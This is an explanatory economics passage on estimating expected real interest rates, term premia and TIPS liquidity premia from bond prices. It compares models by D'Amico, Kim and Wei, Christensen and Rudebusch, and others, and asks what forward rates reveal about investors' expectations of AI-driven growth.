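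Persistence is also hard to estimate, and estimates tend to be too low. By a standard approximation, an estimate of φ from T years of data is too low by (1 + 3φ)/T on average. With twenty years of data, a true φ of 0.95 would come out at about 0.76. That estimate would imply that rates return to normal within a few years, so expected short rates five to ten years ahead would look almost constant. Nearly all movements in long forward rates would then appear to be movements in the term premium.

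*A New Normal for Interest Rates?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2019), which estimates a three-factor model from TIPS prices, illustrates the contrast in precision. In the pricing equation, the parameter that sets how quickly the slope factor fades is 0.385 a year, with a standard error of 0.003. In the forecasting equation, the rate at which the level factor returns to its mean is 0.22 a year, with a standard error of 0.16. Ignoring the other factors, the half-life of a shock to the level factor ranges from less than two years to about thirteen within one standard error of that estimate.

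Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch point out that the likelihood of a flexible model, the measure of fit maximised in estimation, often has many separate peaks. The parameters at these peaks fit the data almost equally well but have very different economic implications. A good fit to yields is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimates of expected short rates are right.

### What surveys contribute

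Surveys of forecasters provide direct evidence on expected short rates, which yields alone leave uncertain. In *Tips from TIPS*, D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2010) added forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters to the data used to estimate their model. They treat each survey forecast as the model's prediction plus an error. They argue that if they used only yields and inflation from 1990 to 2007, the parameter estimates would be unreliable and the estimated path of expected short rates would almost certainly be too smooth.

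The one-factor example shows how surveys help. Suppose forecasters expect the real short rate to average 1.7% in years 5 to 10 when today's rate is 2%, and 0.3% when today's rate is 0%. A two-point difference in today's rate changes their forecast by 1.4 points, so they must expect about 70% of any gap between the rate and its mean to remain, on average, over that period. That corresponds to a φ of 0.95. Their answers also imply a mean of 1%, since they would forecast no change from that rate. Two surveys are therefore enough to determine both φ and the mean, which twenty years of yields could not do, provided that investors share the forecasters' views.

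D'Amico and colleagues limit the surveys' influence on the result. They estimate the size of the errors in the forecasts for 6 and 12 months ahead, which are available monthly. For the forecasts covering the next 5 to 10 years, which appear only twice a year, they fix the standard deviation of the error at 0.75 percentage points. Most of the yields in the model have errors of 0.05 points or less. Since the estimation weights each observation by one over its squared error, a long-range survey answer counts less than one two-hundredth as much as one of those yields. The long-range answers still matter because yields contain so little information about the forecasting equation.

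Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, extended the sample back to 1983 and added survey forecasts of inflation over the next one and ten years. The added years include the long fall in inflation expectations after Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve brought inflation down, which gives the model a clearer example of a persistent movement. The inflation surveys help estimate expected real rates because the Blue Chip interest-rate forecasts are nominal.

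Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch chose not to use surveys, arguing that forecasters and bond investors may not have the same information and that surveys are too infrequent to capture the immediate effect of news. Surveys pose another difficulty when the question is about AI. The expected rate in a model should be the probability-weighted average of possible future rates, but a forecaster asked for one number may give the most likely rate. If so, the survey would omit a 10% chance of very high rates, and a model that relied on it would tend to count the resulting rise in forward rates as a term premium.

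### Models that combine ordinary and indexed bonds

The main reason to model ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS together is that ordinary bonds have a much longer history, but a joint model must also explain inflation. In the model of D'Amico and colleagues, three factors drive ordinary yields, real yields and expected inflation. The real short rate is the nominal short rate minus expected inflation, with a small correction for how inflation surprises affect investors.

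The three factors can't be observed directly, so D'Amico and colleagues estimate them with a Kalman filter. Each week, the filter predicts the factors and the yields and survey answers they imply. It then compares those predictions with the actual data and adjusts its estimates of the factors, giving more weight to more reliable observations. The researchers choose the model parameters that make the observed data most likely. The filter can handle gaps in the data, so they treat TIPS yields as missing for the years before TIPS existed.

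To allow for the poor liquidity of TIPS, the model discounts their payments at the real short rate plus a spread. The spread depends partly on the three common factors and partly on a fourth factor that affects only TIPS. The preferred version also includes a trend that starts high and fades as the TIPS market matures. Leaving out the liquidity premium raises the typical error in the ten-year TIPS yield from 6 to 35 basis points. The model then puts the ten-year real yield as high as 7% in the early 1990s and attributes the whole fall in ordinary yields up to 2003 to real rates. Its estimate of expected inflation over ten years barely moves, even though surveys show that expected inflation fell. An error in modeling TIPS liquidity can therefore distort estimates of expected real short rates even for years before TIPS existed.

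Abrahams and colleagues use six factors that can be calculated directly from data, and they use neither the Kalman filter nor the surveys. Three factors summarise ordinary yields, two summarise the part of TIPS yields that the other factors don't explain, and one is an index of TIPS liquidity. The index averages two signs of a poorly functioning market: how far TIPS yields stray from a smooth curve, and how much less dealers trade TIPS than ordinary Treasuries.

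Because the factors are known, ordinary regressions can do the rest in three steps:

1. A regression of each month's factors on the previous month's gives the forecasting equation.
2. A regression of bond returns on the current and previous month's factors shows how each bond responds to them.
3. A regression across bonds, comparing their responses to the previous month's factors with their responses to the current ones, gives the pricing equation.

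This is fast and fits yields to within a few basis points on average. But the first step relies on just 191 months of data from 1999 to 2014, and nothing else constrains the forecasting equation. Abrahams and colleagues find that expected inflation 5 to 10 years ahead hardly moved from about 2.5%, and they are reassured that this is close to survey forecasts they hadn't used. Kim and colleagues suspect that it hardly moved because the model underestimates persistence, so that expected inflation returns to its mean in less than five years. The same problem would make expected real short rates look too steady. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that fitting yields so closely may make the six-factor model's forecasting equation worse.

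Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch restrict the pricing equation instead. They choose it so that yields follow the Nelson–Siegel curve, the simpler relative of the Svensson curve that the Federal Reserve fits to bond prices. For a real yield with maturity n, their approach gives

y_n = L + S·(1 − e^(−κn))/(κn) + C·[(1 − e^(−κn))/(κn) − e^(−κn)] − a_n,

where L, S and C are the level, slope and curvature factors, κ controls how quickly the effects of slope and curvature fade with maturity, and a_n is a correction for convexity. A one-point rise in L raises all yields by one point. With κ at 0.385, the value from the TIPS-only estimates, a one-point rise in S raises the one-year yield by 0.83 points, the ten-year yield by 0.25 and the thirty-year yield by 0.09. Fixing the factors' roles in this way removes many of the rival peaks in the likelihood.

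Their joint model has four factors, which are separate levels for nominal and real yields and a slope and curvature that the two share. The estimated real short rate is the real level plus 0.71 times the slope. They use no inflation data and derive expected inflation from the difference between the nominal and real short rates. The equation that forecasts the next period's factors from this period's started with sixteen coefficients. They removed the least significant one at a time and used standard statistical criteria to decide when to stop, which left nine. They did not correct for liquidity, but started their TIPS data in 2003 to leave out the market's difficult first years.

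### Models that use indexed bonds alone

Christensen and Rudebusch give two main reasons for using a model that contains only TIPS. Such a model doesn't have to explain inflation or the inflation risk premium, so it avoids errors in modelling them. It is also less affected by the years after 2008 when the Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero, which changed the behaviour of short ordinary yields in ways that Gaussian models can't reproduce. The drawback is a shorter sample, which makes the forecasting equation even harder to estimate.

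Christensen and Rudebusch also skip fitting a yield curve first. The joint models take zero-coupon yields from a fitted curve as data, so any errors in the curve carry over. Christensen and Rudebusch compare the model directly with the price of each bond, dividing by duration so that errors on long and short bonds are comparable. Because prices aren't a linear function of the factors, they use the extended Kalman filter. They leave out bonds in their last year before maturity because of the lag in the inflation adjustment.

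One version of the model has 17 parameters and makes no separate allowance for liquidity. The other has 151 and adds a liquidity factor, following a method that Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell (2020) applied to a joint model of ordinary and indexed bonds. It discounts the payments of bond i at

r_t + β_i·(1 − e^(−g_i·age))·X_t,

where X_t is the liquidity factor, age is the time since the Treasury issued the bond, and β_i and g_i are specific to that bond. The idea is that more and more of each bond ends up with investors who intend to keep it until maturity, so it becomes harder to trade as it ages. A twenty-year TIPS issued ten years ago and a new ten-year TIPS can mature on the same day and make nearly the same kind of payments, yet have different exposures to liquidity. Price differences between bonds like these help the model to separate liquidity from real rates.

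The liquidity factor halves the typical error in yields, from 8.7 to 4.3 basis points. This is unsurprising with nine times as many parameters, and it doesn't show that the forecasting equation is better. Christensen and Rudebusch average the two versions for their preferred estimate. They describe the forecasting equation as perhaps the weakest point of this class of models, and suggest survey data and corrections for biased persistence as possible remedies.

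Durham's *What Do TIPS Say about Real Interest Rates and Required Returns?* (2023) takes up the second of these. His model also uses only TIPS, without surveys or other information from outside markets, and splits their yields into expected real rates, term premia and liquidity premia. It measures liquidity with an observable factor and corrects for biases from persistent factors and short samples. He finds that between July 1999 and September 2022 the equilibrium real rate fell modestly and the premium fell much more. *Nominal U.S. Treasuries Embed Liquidity Premiums, Too* presents his companion model, which makes the same three-way split for ordinary bonds.

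Correcting for bias changes the average error but adds no information to the sample. Surveys do add information, but they measure the expectations of forecasters rather than those of the people who set bond prices. Neither remedy is clearly better, so looking at both kinds of model is sensible.

### How far ahead the estimates reach

Christensen and Rudebusch built their TIPS-only models to estimate r-star. The earlier joint models focused on expected inflation and the inflation risk premium, but economists have since also used them to estimate r-star. The usual horizon for r-star is 5 to 10 years ahead, or roughly 2032 to 2036 as of the end of 2026.

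| Model | Data | Treatment of liquidity | Horizons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amico and colleagues, updated by Kim and colleagues | Ordinary yields up to 10 years, from 1983; TIPS yields of 5 to 10 years, from 1999; inflation; surveys | Unobserved spread | 5 years, 10 years, years 5–10 |
| Abrahams and colleagues | Ordinary and TIPS yields up to 10 years, from 1999; inflation | Observed index | 10 years, years 5–10 |
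| Christensen and colleagues | Ordinary yields up to 10 years, from 1995; TIPS yields of 5 to 10 years, from 2003 | None | 5 years, 10 years, years 5–10 |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | Prices of individual TIPS, from 1998 | None in one version, bond by bond in the other | Years 5–10 |

The Federal Reserve Board publishes daily results from the D'Amico, Kim and Wei model and usually updates them monthly. In their 2026 paper on r-star, Christensen and Rudebusch use daily estimates from that model, the Nelson–Siegel model and both TIPS-only models, whose levels differ by about a percentage point. All four cover only years 5 to 10.

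Three of the models in the table use no yields beyond ten years, so they have no data on the later decades. The TIPS-only models include bonds of up to thirty years, but Christensen and Rudebusch decided against a longer horizon because they didn't think their sample contained enough information about expected rates beyond ten years.

These models can forecast short rates at any horizon, but the forecasts soon stop depending on bond prices because expected rates return to a fixed mean. In the simpler TIPS-only model, with data to 2016, the parameters imply a mean real short rate of 1.1%. The slowest-moving part of the forecast loses half its distance from the mean about every six years, so only about 6% is left after 25 years. The model's expected rate for years 20 to 30 would therefore be close to 1.1% on almost any date, whatever investors believed about AI. The version with a liquidity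 factor implies a mean of 1.9%. D'Amico and colleagues, using surveys, found a factor with a half-life of about 13 years, which would still leave about a quarter of a shock after 25 years.

If investors came to expect AI to raise real rates in the 2040s and 2050s, forward rates for those decades would rise, but a model with a fixed mean would assign most of the rise to the term premium. One could instead assume that rates have no fixed mean, so that shocks are permanent. In the one-factor example, the expected short rate for years 20 to 30 is 1.0% if φ is 0.8, 1.3% if φ is 0.95 and 2.0% if shocks are permanent. Christensen and Rudebusch report that their main results hold if they allow permanent shocks, but those results concern years 5 to 10, where this assumption matters much less.

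Gaussian models have a separate problem at every horizon. They assume that the spread of the shocks never changes, so their convexity adjustment for a given horizon doesn't change either. In the simpler TIPS-only model, this adjustment lowers the forward rate by about 0.4 points for years 5 to 10 and 1.1 points for years 20 to 30 on every date. In the earlier example of a 20% chance of real rates of 15%, the forward rate rose by one point while the expected short rate rose by 2.6, because the convexity effect grew. A Gaussian model would divide the one-point rise between the expected short rate and the term premium. It could match the 2.6-point rise only if its estimate of the premium happened to fall by 1.6 points.

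## How far do the models' estimates agree, and how well have they forecast?

The previous section's models all fit bond prices closely, but their estimates of the expected real short rate over the same five years can differ by a percentage point. The estimates differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how persistent real rates are, which can't be estimated precisely from a few decades of data. Those decades also include a long run of forecasts that were too high, which makes it harder to know what investors expected at the time.

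### Why persistence decides the split

Suppose the real short rate rises by one percentage point. If shocks keep 90% of their size from each year to the next, 12% of the rise is left after twenty years. If they keep 98%, 67% is left. Averaged over years 20 to 30, the rise adds 0.08 points to the expected short rate at 90% persistence and 0.61 points at 98%. If the forward rate for that decade rose by 0.6 points at the same time, an economist who assumed 98% persistence would attribute the whole increase to expected short rates, while one who assumed 90% would attribute nearly all of it to the term premium.

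Forty years of data are barely enough to distinguish these two cases. A regression on forty annual observations would give about 0.81 on average if the true figure were 0.90, and about 0.88 if it were 0.98, according to the bias approximation given earlier. The standard error is about 0.07 if the true figure is 0.90. An estimate of 0.85 would not be unusual in either case.

*Expected inflation and other determinants of Treasury yields* (Duffee, 2013) combines ordinary US Treasury yields with survey forecasts of inflation from 1968 to 2013 to study what drives unexpected quarterly movements in yields. News about inflation over a bond's life accounts for only 10 to 20% of their variance. The rest comes from expected real short rates and term premia. Duffee concludes that the data can't separate these two, because the confidence bounds are so wide that either could dominate.

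His estimates for a typical shock to the real short rate show why. The short rate rises by almost a full percentage point, and the five-year yield by a little less than half a point. According to the point estimates, the shock then fades too quickly for expected short rates over the next five years to explain the whole rise in the yield, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points for the term premium. But the confidence bounds also allow the shock to fade slowly, in which case the term premium might not have moved at all.

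Duffee gives two explanations that fit the evidence. One is that term premia jump and fade with real rates. The other is that shocks to real rates usually last a long time and investors price bonds accordingly, but the shocks in this sample happened to fade unusually fast. He cannot reject either explanation with forty-five years of data. Older studies mostly found that real rates are highly persistent, but he notes that rates that return slowly to a fixed average are hard to distinguish from rates whose average occasionally changes.

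### Correcting for small samples

Since the direction of the bias is known, one remedy is to estimate its size and remove it. Bauer, Rudebusch and Wu (2011) do this by simulation in *Correcting Estimation Bias in Dynamic Term Structure Models*. They pick a trial value for the parameters of the forecasting equation, generate many artificial samples as long as the real one, and run the usual regression on each. They then adjust the trial value until the average result matches the estimate from the real data.

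They applied the method to a three-factor model of ordinary US yields from 1990 to 2007. Without the correction, a shock to the general level of yields faded by half in two years. With it, this took about 22 years, or 11 if they matched the median of the simulated estimates instead of the mean. The correction also made the expected short rate four years ahead three to four times as volatile, and that rate then accounted for a considerable part of the long decline in forward rates. The model fit yields almost equally well with and without the correction, with a typical error of about six basis points.

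The correction often goes too far. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial samples from a process in which rates always return to their average. The version that matches the mean produced a forecasting equation in which rates would diverge to infinity in 63% of the samples, and the version that matches the median did so in 53%. In those cases, they shrink the correction until the equation is stable, so the final estimate of persistence depends partly on the cutoff they choose for stability.

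*Comment on "Term Premia and Inflation Uncertainty"* (Bauer, Rudebusch and Wu, 2013) re-estimates the term premia that Jonathan Wright had derived for ten countries from yields, inflation and growth between 1990 and 2009. Wright's expected short rates five to ten years ahead barely moved in several countries, so the term premium accounted for almost the entire fall in forward rates. Bauer and colleagues found this implausible. In the US, Britain and Australia, Wright's expected nominal short rates had fallen by less than surveyed inflation expectations, which would mean that investors expected higher real rates at the end of the period than at the beginning, although interest rates had generally been falling.

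The corrected estimates reverse this, implying that the expected real short rate fell by more than 2.5 percentage points in the US and by more than 5 in Germany. Bauer and colleagues concede that the correction probably overshoots in these two countries. They also report that the gap between the corrected and uncorrected estimates is always smaller than the width of the confidence intervals. In his reply, *Term Premia and Inflation Uncertainty*, Wright (2014) agrees that the estimates are imprecise but argues that the uncorrected ones are closer to what forecasters said in surveys.

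Surveys can also be used in the estimation itself. Kim and Orphanides (2012), in *Term Structure Estimation with Survey Data on Interest Rate Forecasts*, proposed this as a solution to the small-sample problem, and D'Amico, Kim and Wei took the same approach in their model of TIPS. One objection is that forecasters may not think like bond investors. There is also evidence that surveys can reintroduce the problem they were meant to solve. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Christensen and Rudebusch, in which a well-known model that uses surveys forecast less accurately than a model estimated from yields alone. The survey model's expected short rates returned to their average too quickly. So neither remedy settles how persistent rates are, and the two sometimes shift the estimates in opposite directions.

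### Letting the long-run rate drift

Both remedies normally keep the assumption that rates eventually return to a fixed average. Bauer and Rudebusch (2019), in *Interest Rates Under Falling Stars*, drop it. They split the short rate into a trend that can wander anywhere and a cycle that fades. With a single cyclical factor, and written for real rates, the forecast for h years ahead is

expected short rate = r\*_t + φ^h·(r_t − r\*_t),

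where r_t is today's short rate, r\*_t is today's trend and φ is the persistence of the cycle. The trend follows a random walk, which means the best forecast of its future value is its current value. Once the cycle has faded, the expected short rate is simply today's trend.

Bauer and Rudebusch estimate the model on ordinary bonds, so their trend is the sum of r-star and trend inflation. Between 1980–82 and 2015–17, the forward rate for five to ten years ahead fell by almost 10 percentage points. A model with a fixed average attributes 75% of the fall to the term premium, while the drifting-trend model attributes 35% or 37% to it, depending on how they estimate the trend. From the same bond prices, the first model therefore estimates that the expected short rate fell by about 2.5 points, and the second estimates that it fell by more than 6.

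John Cochrane pointed out that models in which rates return to a fixed average attribute almost all the slow movements in rates to the term premium, while models in which every change is permanent attribute almost everything to expectations. The drifting trend gives an answer between these two, but the exact split depends on how the trend is measured. In one version, Bauer and Rudebusch build it from surveys of long-run inflation expectations and an average of several existing estimates of r-star. In the other, they infer it from yields and impose a degree of smoothness in advance.

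Other modelling choices give different estimates. Crump, Eusepi and Moench also let the trend drift but tie it to surveys of professional forecasters. They find that expected real short rates fluctuated around 2% for thirty years, and that yields fell mainly because expected inflation and term premia fell. Bauer and Rudebusch calculate that the term premium explains 53 to 56% of the variance of long forward rates in that work, compared with 35% in their own model over the same years.

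If investors came to expect AI to raise real rates permanently from the 2040s, a model with a fixed average would attribute most of the rise in forward rates to term premium. A model with a drifting trend can represent a permanent rise, but not a delayed one. Its cycle fades within a few years, so a higher trend raises expected short rates for the 2030s almost as much as for the 2050s. Representing the delay would require a trend that changes at a specified future date, which none of these models has. The version built from surveys and macroeconomic estimates also relies on estimates of r-star, most of which use past inflation, output and interest rates and so may not move until AI has already changed the economy.

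### Different estimates for the same date

An estimate of what investors expected on a given day ought not to depend much on which other years are in the sample. Li (2026), in *Estimating the Term Premium*, tested this on the model that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses for its published term premia, a close relative of the six-factor model of Abrahams and colleagues. He fitted the same model to ordinary Treasury yields over five different periods and compared the results for the dates they share. Some of the largest gaps in the expected nominal short rate five to ten years ahead were:

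| Date of the estimate | Higher estimate (sample) | Lower estimate (sample) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | 9.29% (1961–2020) | 4.70% (1981–2011) | 4.6 |
| July 1988 | 4.79% (1987–2020) | 3.31% (1981–2020) | 1.5 |
| September 1989 | 5.85% (1961–2020) | 3.82% (1987–2011) | 2.0 |
| December 2011 | 2.35% (1981–2011) | 0.58% (1987–2020) | 1.8 |

The 1981 gap is the widest. With the 1981–2011 sample, the model's forecast returns to about the average short rate within five to ten years, while with the 1961–2020 sample it is still more than four points above the average. Differences in average short rates explain little of this gap, since three-month yields averaged 4.9% in the shorter sample and 4.8% in the longer one.

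Li found that correcting for bias brings the estimates closer together but leaves substantial gaps in the 1980s, the early 2000s and the 2010s. When the model includes a drifting trend, the estimates from different samples almost coincide. This is an advantage over the fixed-average model, although stable estimates can still be wrong. Li found similar instability and a similar improvement in other rich countries, where the data mostly begin in the early 1990s.

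The sample used to fit a model also affects how it divides a sudden move in yields between expected short rates and the term premium. In Li's data for 1995 to 2011, a one-point surprise in monetary policy raised the ten-year yield by 0.31 points. With the fixed-average model, the estimated rise in expected short rates is 0.17 points when he fits it to 1987–2011 and 0.38 when he fits it to 1961–2020. With the drifting-trend model, it is 0.44. The estimated change in the term premium therefore ranges from a rise of 0.14 points to a fall of 0.13. Abrahams and colleagues, using TIPS as well as ordinary bonds for 1999 to 2008, attribute the whole response of distant real forward rates to the real term premium. Anyone who uses such a model to interpret how yields react to news about AI faces the same uncertainty.

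The four daily real-rate series that Christensen and Rudebusch use differ by about one percentage point. A 20% chance of AI arriving within a twenty-year window could add 1.1 points to the forward rate, which is only slightly more than that gap, so the level of any one series is weak evidence about AI.

The four models agree better about changes than about levels:

| Model | Date of lowest estimate | Rise by September 2025, in points |
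|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, ordinary bonds and TIPS | August 2020 | 0.96 |
| D'Amico and colleagues, with surveys | August 2020 | 1.47 |
| TIPS only, no liquidity adjustment | November 2021 | 1.23 |
| TIPS only, with liquidity adjustment | May 2021 | 1.00 |

All four models show a rise of at least about one percentage point, but the largest rise is 50% larger than the smallest, and the dates of the lows are up to fifteen months apart. Their agreement is also less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be, because they all use prices from the same TIPS market and, in their standard form, assume that rates return to a fixed average. A mistake in that assumption would affect all four.

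Surveys provide a partial check on the models. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate the expected real short rate by subtracting forecasters' long-run inflation projections from their projections for the Federal Reserve's policy rate. This estimate fell by just over two percentage points between 2007 and 2020, then recovered by one point by 2025. The median of the four models fell less, by a little more than one point, and rose by about a point after its low in 2021. One would expect this difference if the models' fixed averages held their estimates up while forecasters were lowering theirs.

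### How the forecasts turned out

If a model describes expectations well, and investors forecast reasonably well, the model's expected rates should resemble the rates that follow. Bauer and Rudebusch tested this for the ten-year Treasury yield. For each quarter from 1976 to 2008, they re-estimated their models using only the data available at the time and forecast the yield one to ten years ahead. The forecasts end in 2008 so that even the longest could be checked by 2018.

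The fixed-average model did substantially worse than a forecast of no change in the yield. The drifting-trend model did slightly better than the no-change forecast, and at ten years ahead its typical error was about 40% smaller than the fixed-average model's. This is the best evidence for a drifting trend, but the 127 quarterly forecasts are far from independent. Ten-year forecasts made a quarter apart cover nearly the same years, and the whole exercise spans only about four separate decades. Yields were falling for most of that time, which favours any model that lets the long-run average fall too.

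Professional forecasters did worse than the no-change forecast. Bauer and Rudebusch compared 48 rounds of the Blue Chip survey, from March 1988 to December 2011, with the yields that followed over the next five calendar years. The forecasts were consistently too high, especially at longer horizons, because forecasters kept expecting yields to return to levels that had once been normal. Survey forecasts of inflation have been much more accurate, so most of the error was probably in real yields. But forecasting a ten-year yield also means forecasting its term premium, so wrong expectations about short rates may account for only part of the error.

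Forecasts from indexed bonds were no more accurate. At the start of 2000, ten-year and thirty-year TIPS both yielded a little over 4%, so the real forward rate for 2010 to 2030 was also a little over 4%. From 2010 to 2025, three-month Treasury bills returned about 1% a year less than inflation, which makes the forward rate about five percentage points too high so far. Some of that gap was a liquidity premium, because TIPS were new and hard to trade, but much of it came from a fall in real rates that few people foresaw.

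The same thing happened in Britain, where the indexed market was older. Index-linked gilts with ten and twenty years to run both yielded roughly 2% in 2000, implying a real rate of roughly 2% for the 2010s. In that decade the Bank of England never raised its policy rate above 0.75%, while the retail price index, which determines the payments on these gilts, rose by about 3% a year. The real short rate averaged about −2.5%, more than four percentage points below the forward rate. Both countries' errors reflect the 2008 financial crisis and the years of very low rates that followed, so they are not independent evidence.

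An estimate of what investors expected can be accurate even if their expectations turned out to be wrong, but term-structure models tend to mismeasure mistaken expectations. Bauer and Rudebusch point out that these models assume rational expectations, so if investors make the same mistake for years, it ends up in the estimated risk premium. Suppose investors in 2000 expected real rates of 3% in the 2010s. A model fitted to data up to 2025, which include the lower rates that followed, would probably estimate a lower expectation and attribute the rest of the forward rate to a term premium. Similarly, if investors now expect AI to raise real rates and it doesn't, a model estimated in the 2050s could attribute the rise they expected to a term premium.

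After 2020 the errors went in the other direction. At the end of that year, five-year TIPS yielded about −1.6% and ten-year TIPS about −1.1%, which puts the forward rate for 2026 to 2030 at about −0.6%. From 2021 to 2025, Treasury bills returned about 1.1% a year less than inflation, so the five-year yield was only half a point too low. The error was this small partly by luck, because inflation and the interest rates that the Federal Reserve set in response were both far higher than investors had expected, and the two surprises largely cancelled out.

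It is too early to judge the −0.6% estimate, but expectations for the later 2020s and beyond have moved well away from it. Forecasters' long-run real rate has risen by a percentage point since 2020, and the estimates from all four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use have risen by about as much or more. Taken at face value, the forward rates of 2020 would have been strong evidence that investors did not expect growth to accelerate much. Within five years, investors had revised those rates by more than the one-point gap between the models' estimates.

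## What else does the yield on an inflation-indexed bond contain?

The models compared above infer real rates largely from indexed bonds, so anything else that moves those bonds' yields can end up in their estimates. In November 2026, the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest in 24 years according to David Enna, who writes the blog Tipswatch. A yield like this overstates the riskless real rate if investors want extra pay for a bond that is hard to sell or might default. It understates the riskless rate if they value the bond for something besides its payments, such as its use as collateral. Leaving aside the small print of the contract,

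indexed yield = riskless real yield + liquidity premium + default compensation − convenience yield.

Economists have studied the liquidity premium most. Their estimates of its US average range from about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. It may have reached three points or more at the height of the 2008 crisis.

### Signs of poor liquidity

D'Amico and colleagues describe talk around 2001 that the Treasury might stop issuing TIPS because demand was weak, and Abrahams and colleagues say the Treasury renewed its commitment to them in 2003. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its large stock of TIPS came onto the market while traders were struggling to borrow.

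Even in calmer times, TIPS cost more to trade than nominal Treasuries. In *The TIPS Liquidity Premium*, Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell (2017) compared the yields at which dealers bought and sold bonds between 2011 and 2016. The gap was about 4 basis points for older five- and ten-year TIPS and 0.4 for ten-year Treasury notes.

D'Amico and colleagues looked for a sign of poor liquidity in the yields themselves. If TIPS yields reflected only real rates, breakeven inflation would consist of expected inflation and the inflation risk premium. Ordinary yields contain both, so a few ordinary yields should explain most movements in ten-year breakeven inflation. From 1999 to early 2007, three ordinary yields explained only 32% of those movements. Something specific to TIPS could account for the rest. So could a rise in real rates offset by an equal fall in expected inflation, which would change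 breakeven inflation but not ordinary yields.

### Estimates from a term-structure model

D'Amico, Kim and Wei model the liquidity premium as the difference between the TIPS yield and the real yield that best fits ordinary bonds, inflation and surveys. In their 2009 draft, they estimated it at one to two percentage points in the early years of TIPS. In the 2014 version, they reduced that estimate to at most one point and estimated a peak of 3.5 points during the financial crisis, which they lowered to three in the final version.

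The survey forecasts help determine the estimated premium, so errors in them can distort it. If forecasters expect inflation of 2.5% and the investors who set bond prices expect 2.2%, the model can overstate the liquidity premium by 0.3 points. Still, observable measures of trading conditions in TIPS explain about 80% of the variation in the 2009 estimates, which would be unlikely if the estimated premium were mostly survey error.

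### Estimates from trading and funding conditions

Pflueger and Viceira use a regression instead. They relate breakeven inflation b to a set of liquidity indicators X, while controlling for expected inflation πᵉ:

b = a₁ + a₂·X + a₃·πᵉ + ε, so that the liquidity premium is −a₂·X.

For the US, X contains three indicators:

- the extra yield on older ordinary Treasuries compared with the newest one, which rises when investors want only the most tradable bonds;
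- the volume of trading in TIPS relative to ordinary Treasuries;
- the difference between breakeven inflation and the equivalent rate in the swap market, which reflects the cost of holding TIPS with borrowed money.

With these indicators added, the regression explains 59% of breakeven movements, up from 31%. The estimated premium on ten-year TIPS averaged 64 basis points. It was 70 to 100 basis points in the early 2000s, over 200 in the crisis and 40 at the end of 2014. The growth of TIPS trading alone lowered the premium by 29 basis points over the sample.

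A regression like this tracks changes in the liquidity premium better than it measures the premium's level. Pflueger and Viceira treat the highest relative trading volume in their sample as perfect liquidity, which makes their estimate too low if TIPS were still hard to trade then. The regression also leaves out the inflation risk premium, as Andreasen and colleagues point out, and this can make the estimate too high. In 2008 investors began to fear deflation just as trading fell sharply. Breakeven inflation fell for both reasons, and the regression may have attributed too much of the fall to liquidity.

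Between 1999 and 2014, ten-year breakeven inflation averaged 2.25%, while forecasters expected inflation of 2.43%. Adding the estimated liquidity premium to breakeven inflation gives 2.90%, so if investors agreed with the forecasters, the inflation risk premium would have to average almost half a percentage point. Kim and colleagues think that this premium has been low or even negative in recent decades. If it averaged zero, and investors still agreed with the forecasters, the liquidity premium averaged only 0.18 percentage points.

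Trading costs can't explain a premium of 64 basis points. Pflueger and Viceira cite evidence that the gap between buying and selling yields for TIPS was at most 10 basis points even in the crisis, which justifies a premium of about one basis point a year for an investor who holds a bond for ten years. Most of the premium must therefore compensate investors for something else, such as the risk of having to sell in a panic. Consistent with this, they find that the part of TIPS returns due to liquidity tends to be poor when the stock market falls.

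### Estimates from individual bonds

Andreasen and colleagues infer the liquidity premium from price differences between similar TIPS, using the bond-by-bond liquidity factor that Christensen and Rudebusch adopted in their TIPS-only model. The method assumes that bonds become harder to trade as they age, and the gap between buying and selling yields on ten-year TIPS does widen by about one basis point with each year of age.

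For TIPS of up to ten years, the premium averaged 34 basis points between 1997 and 2013, with a standard deviation of 30. Including it in the model cut the typical error in fitting TIPS yields from 14.6 to 4.9 basis points. More persuasively, it also improved the model's inflation forecasts and brought them closer to survey forecasts, although the estimation used neither inflation data nor surveys.

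The average level of 34 basis points is less certain. After adjustment for coupons and deflation protection, the yields on TIPS that mature on the same day but were issued at different times differ by only one to four basis points on average. Most of the 34 basis points must therefore come from the model's other assumptions, including those that link TIPS to ordinary yields.

### The price gap between TIPS and ordinary Treasuries

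Inflation swaps allow a more direct comparison. In a swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. An investor who buys an ordinary Treasury and receives inflation through a swap has built something close to a TIPS.

Suppose an ordinary five-year Treasury yields 4.5%, a five-year TIPS yields 2.2%, and the fixed rate on a five-year inflation swap is 2.6%. An investor who buys the ordinary Treasury and uses the swap to exchange the fixed rate for actual inflation earns a real yield of 4.5 − 2.6 = 1.9%. That is 0.3 percentage points less than the TIPS yields, for almost the same inflation-protected payments.

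Matthias Fleckenstein, Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig drew attention to this gap and found that it averaged about 55 basis points between 2004 and 2009. The New York Fed economist Guillaume Roussellet puts the average for five-year bonds at about 30 basis points since 2004 in *Exploring the TIPS‑Treasury Valuation Puzzle* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). In principle, traders could profit by buying TIPS and selling the home-made version, but they would have to borrow to do it and might wait years for the prices to converge. Pflueger and Viceira report that the ten-year gap stayed between 15 and 45 basis points outside the crisis and reached 113 in December 2008, when few traders could borrow.

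The gap reflects the liquidity of inflation swaps as well as TIPS, because swaps trade thinly too. If dealers add a margin to the fixed rate, the gap equals the TIPS premium plus that margin. *Could the U.S. Treasury Benefit from Issuing More TIPS?*, by Jens Christensen and James Gillan, uses swaps to set a model-free range for the premium. As long as poor liquidity can only raise TIPS yields and swap rates, the premium can be no larger than the gap.

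| Source and method | Bonds and period | Average, in points | Notable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amico and colleagues, term-structure model | US, from 1999 | – | Up to 1.0 in early years, 3.0 to 3.5 in 2008 |
| Pflueger and Viceira, regression | US, 10-year, 1999–2014 | 0.64 | Over 2.0 in 2008–09, 0.4 at end of 2014 |
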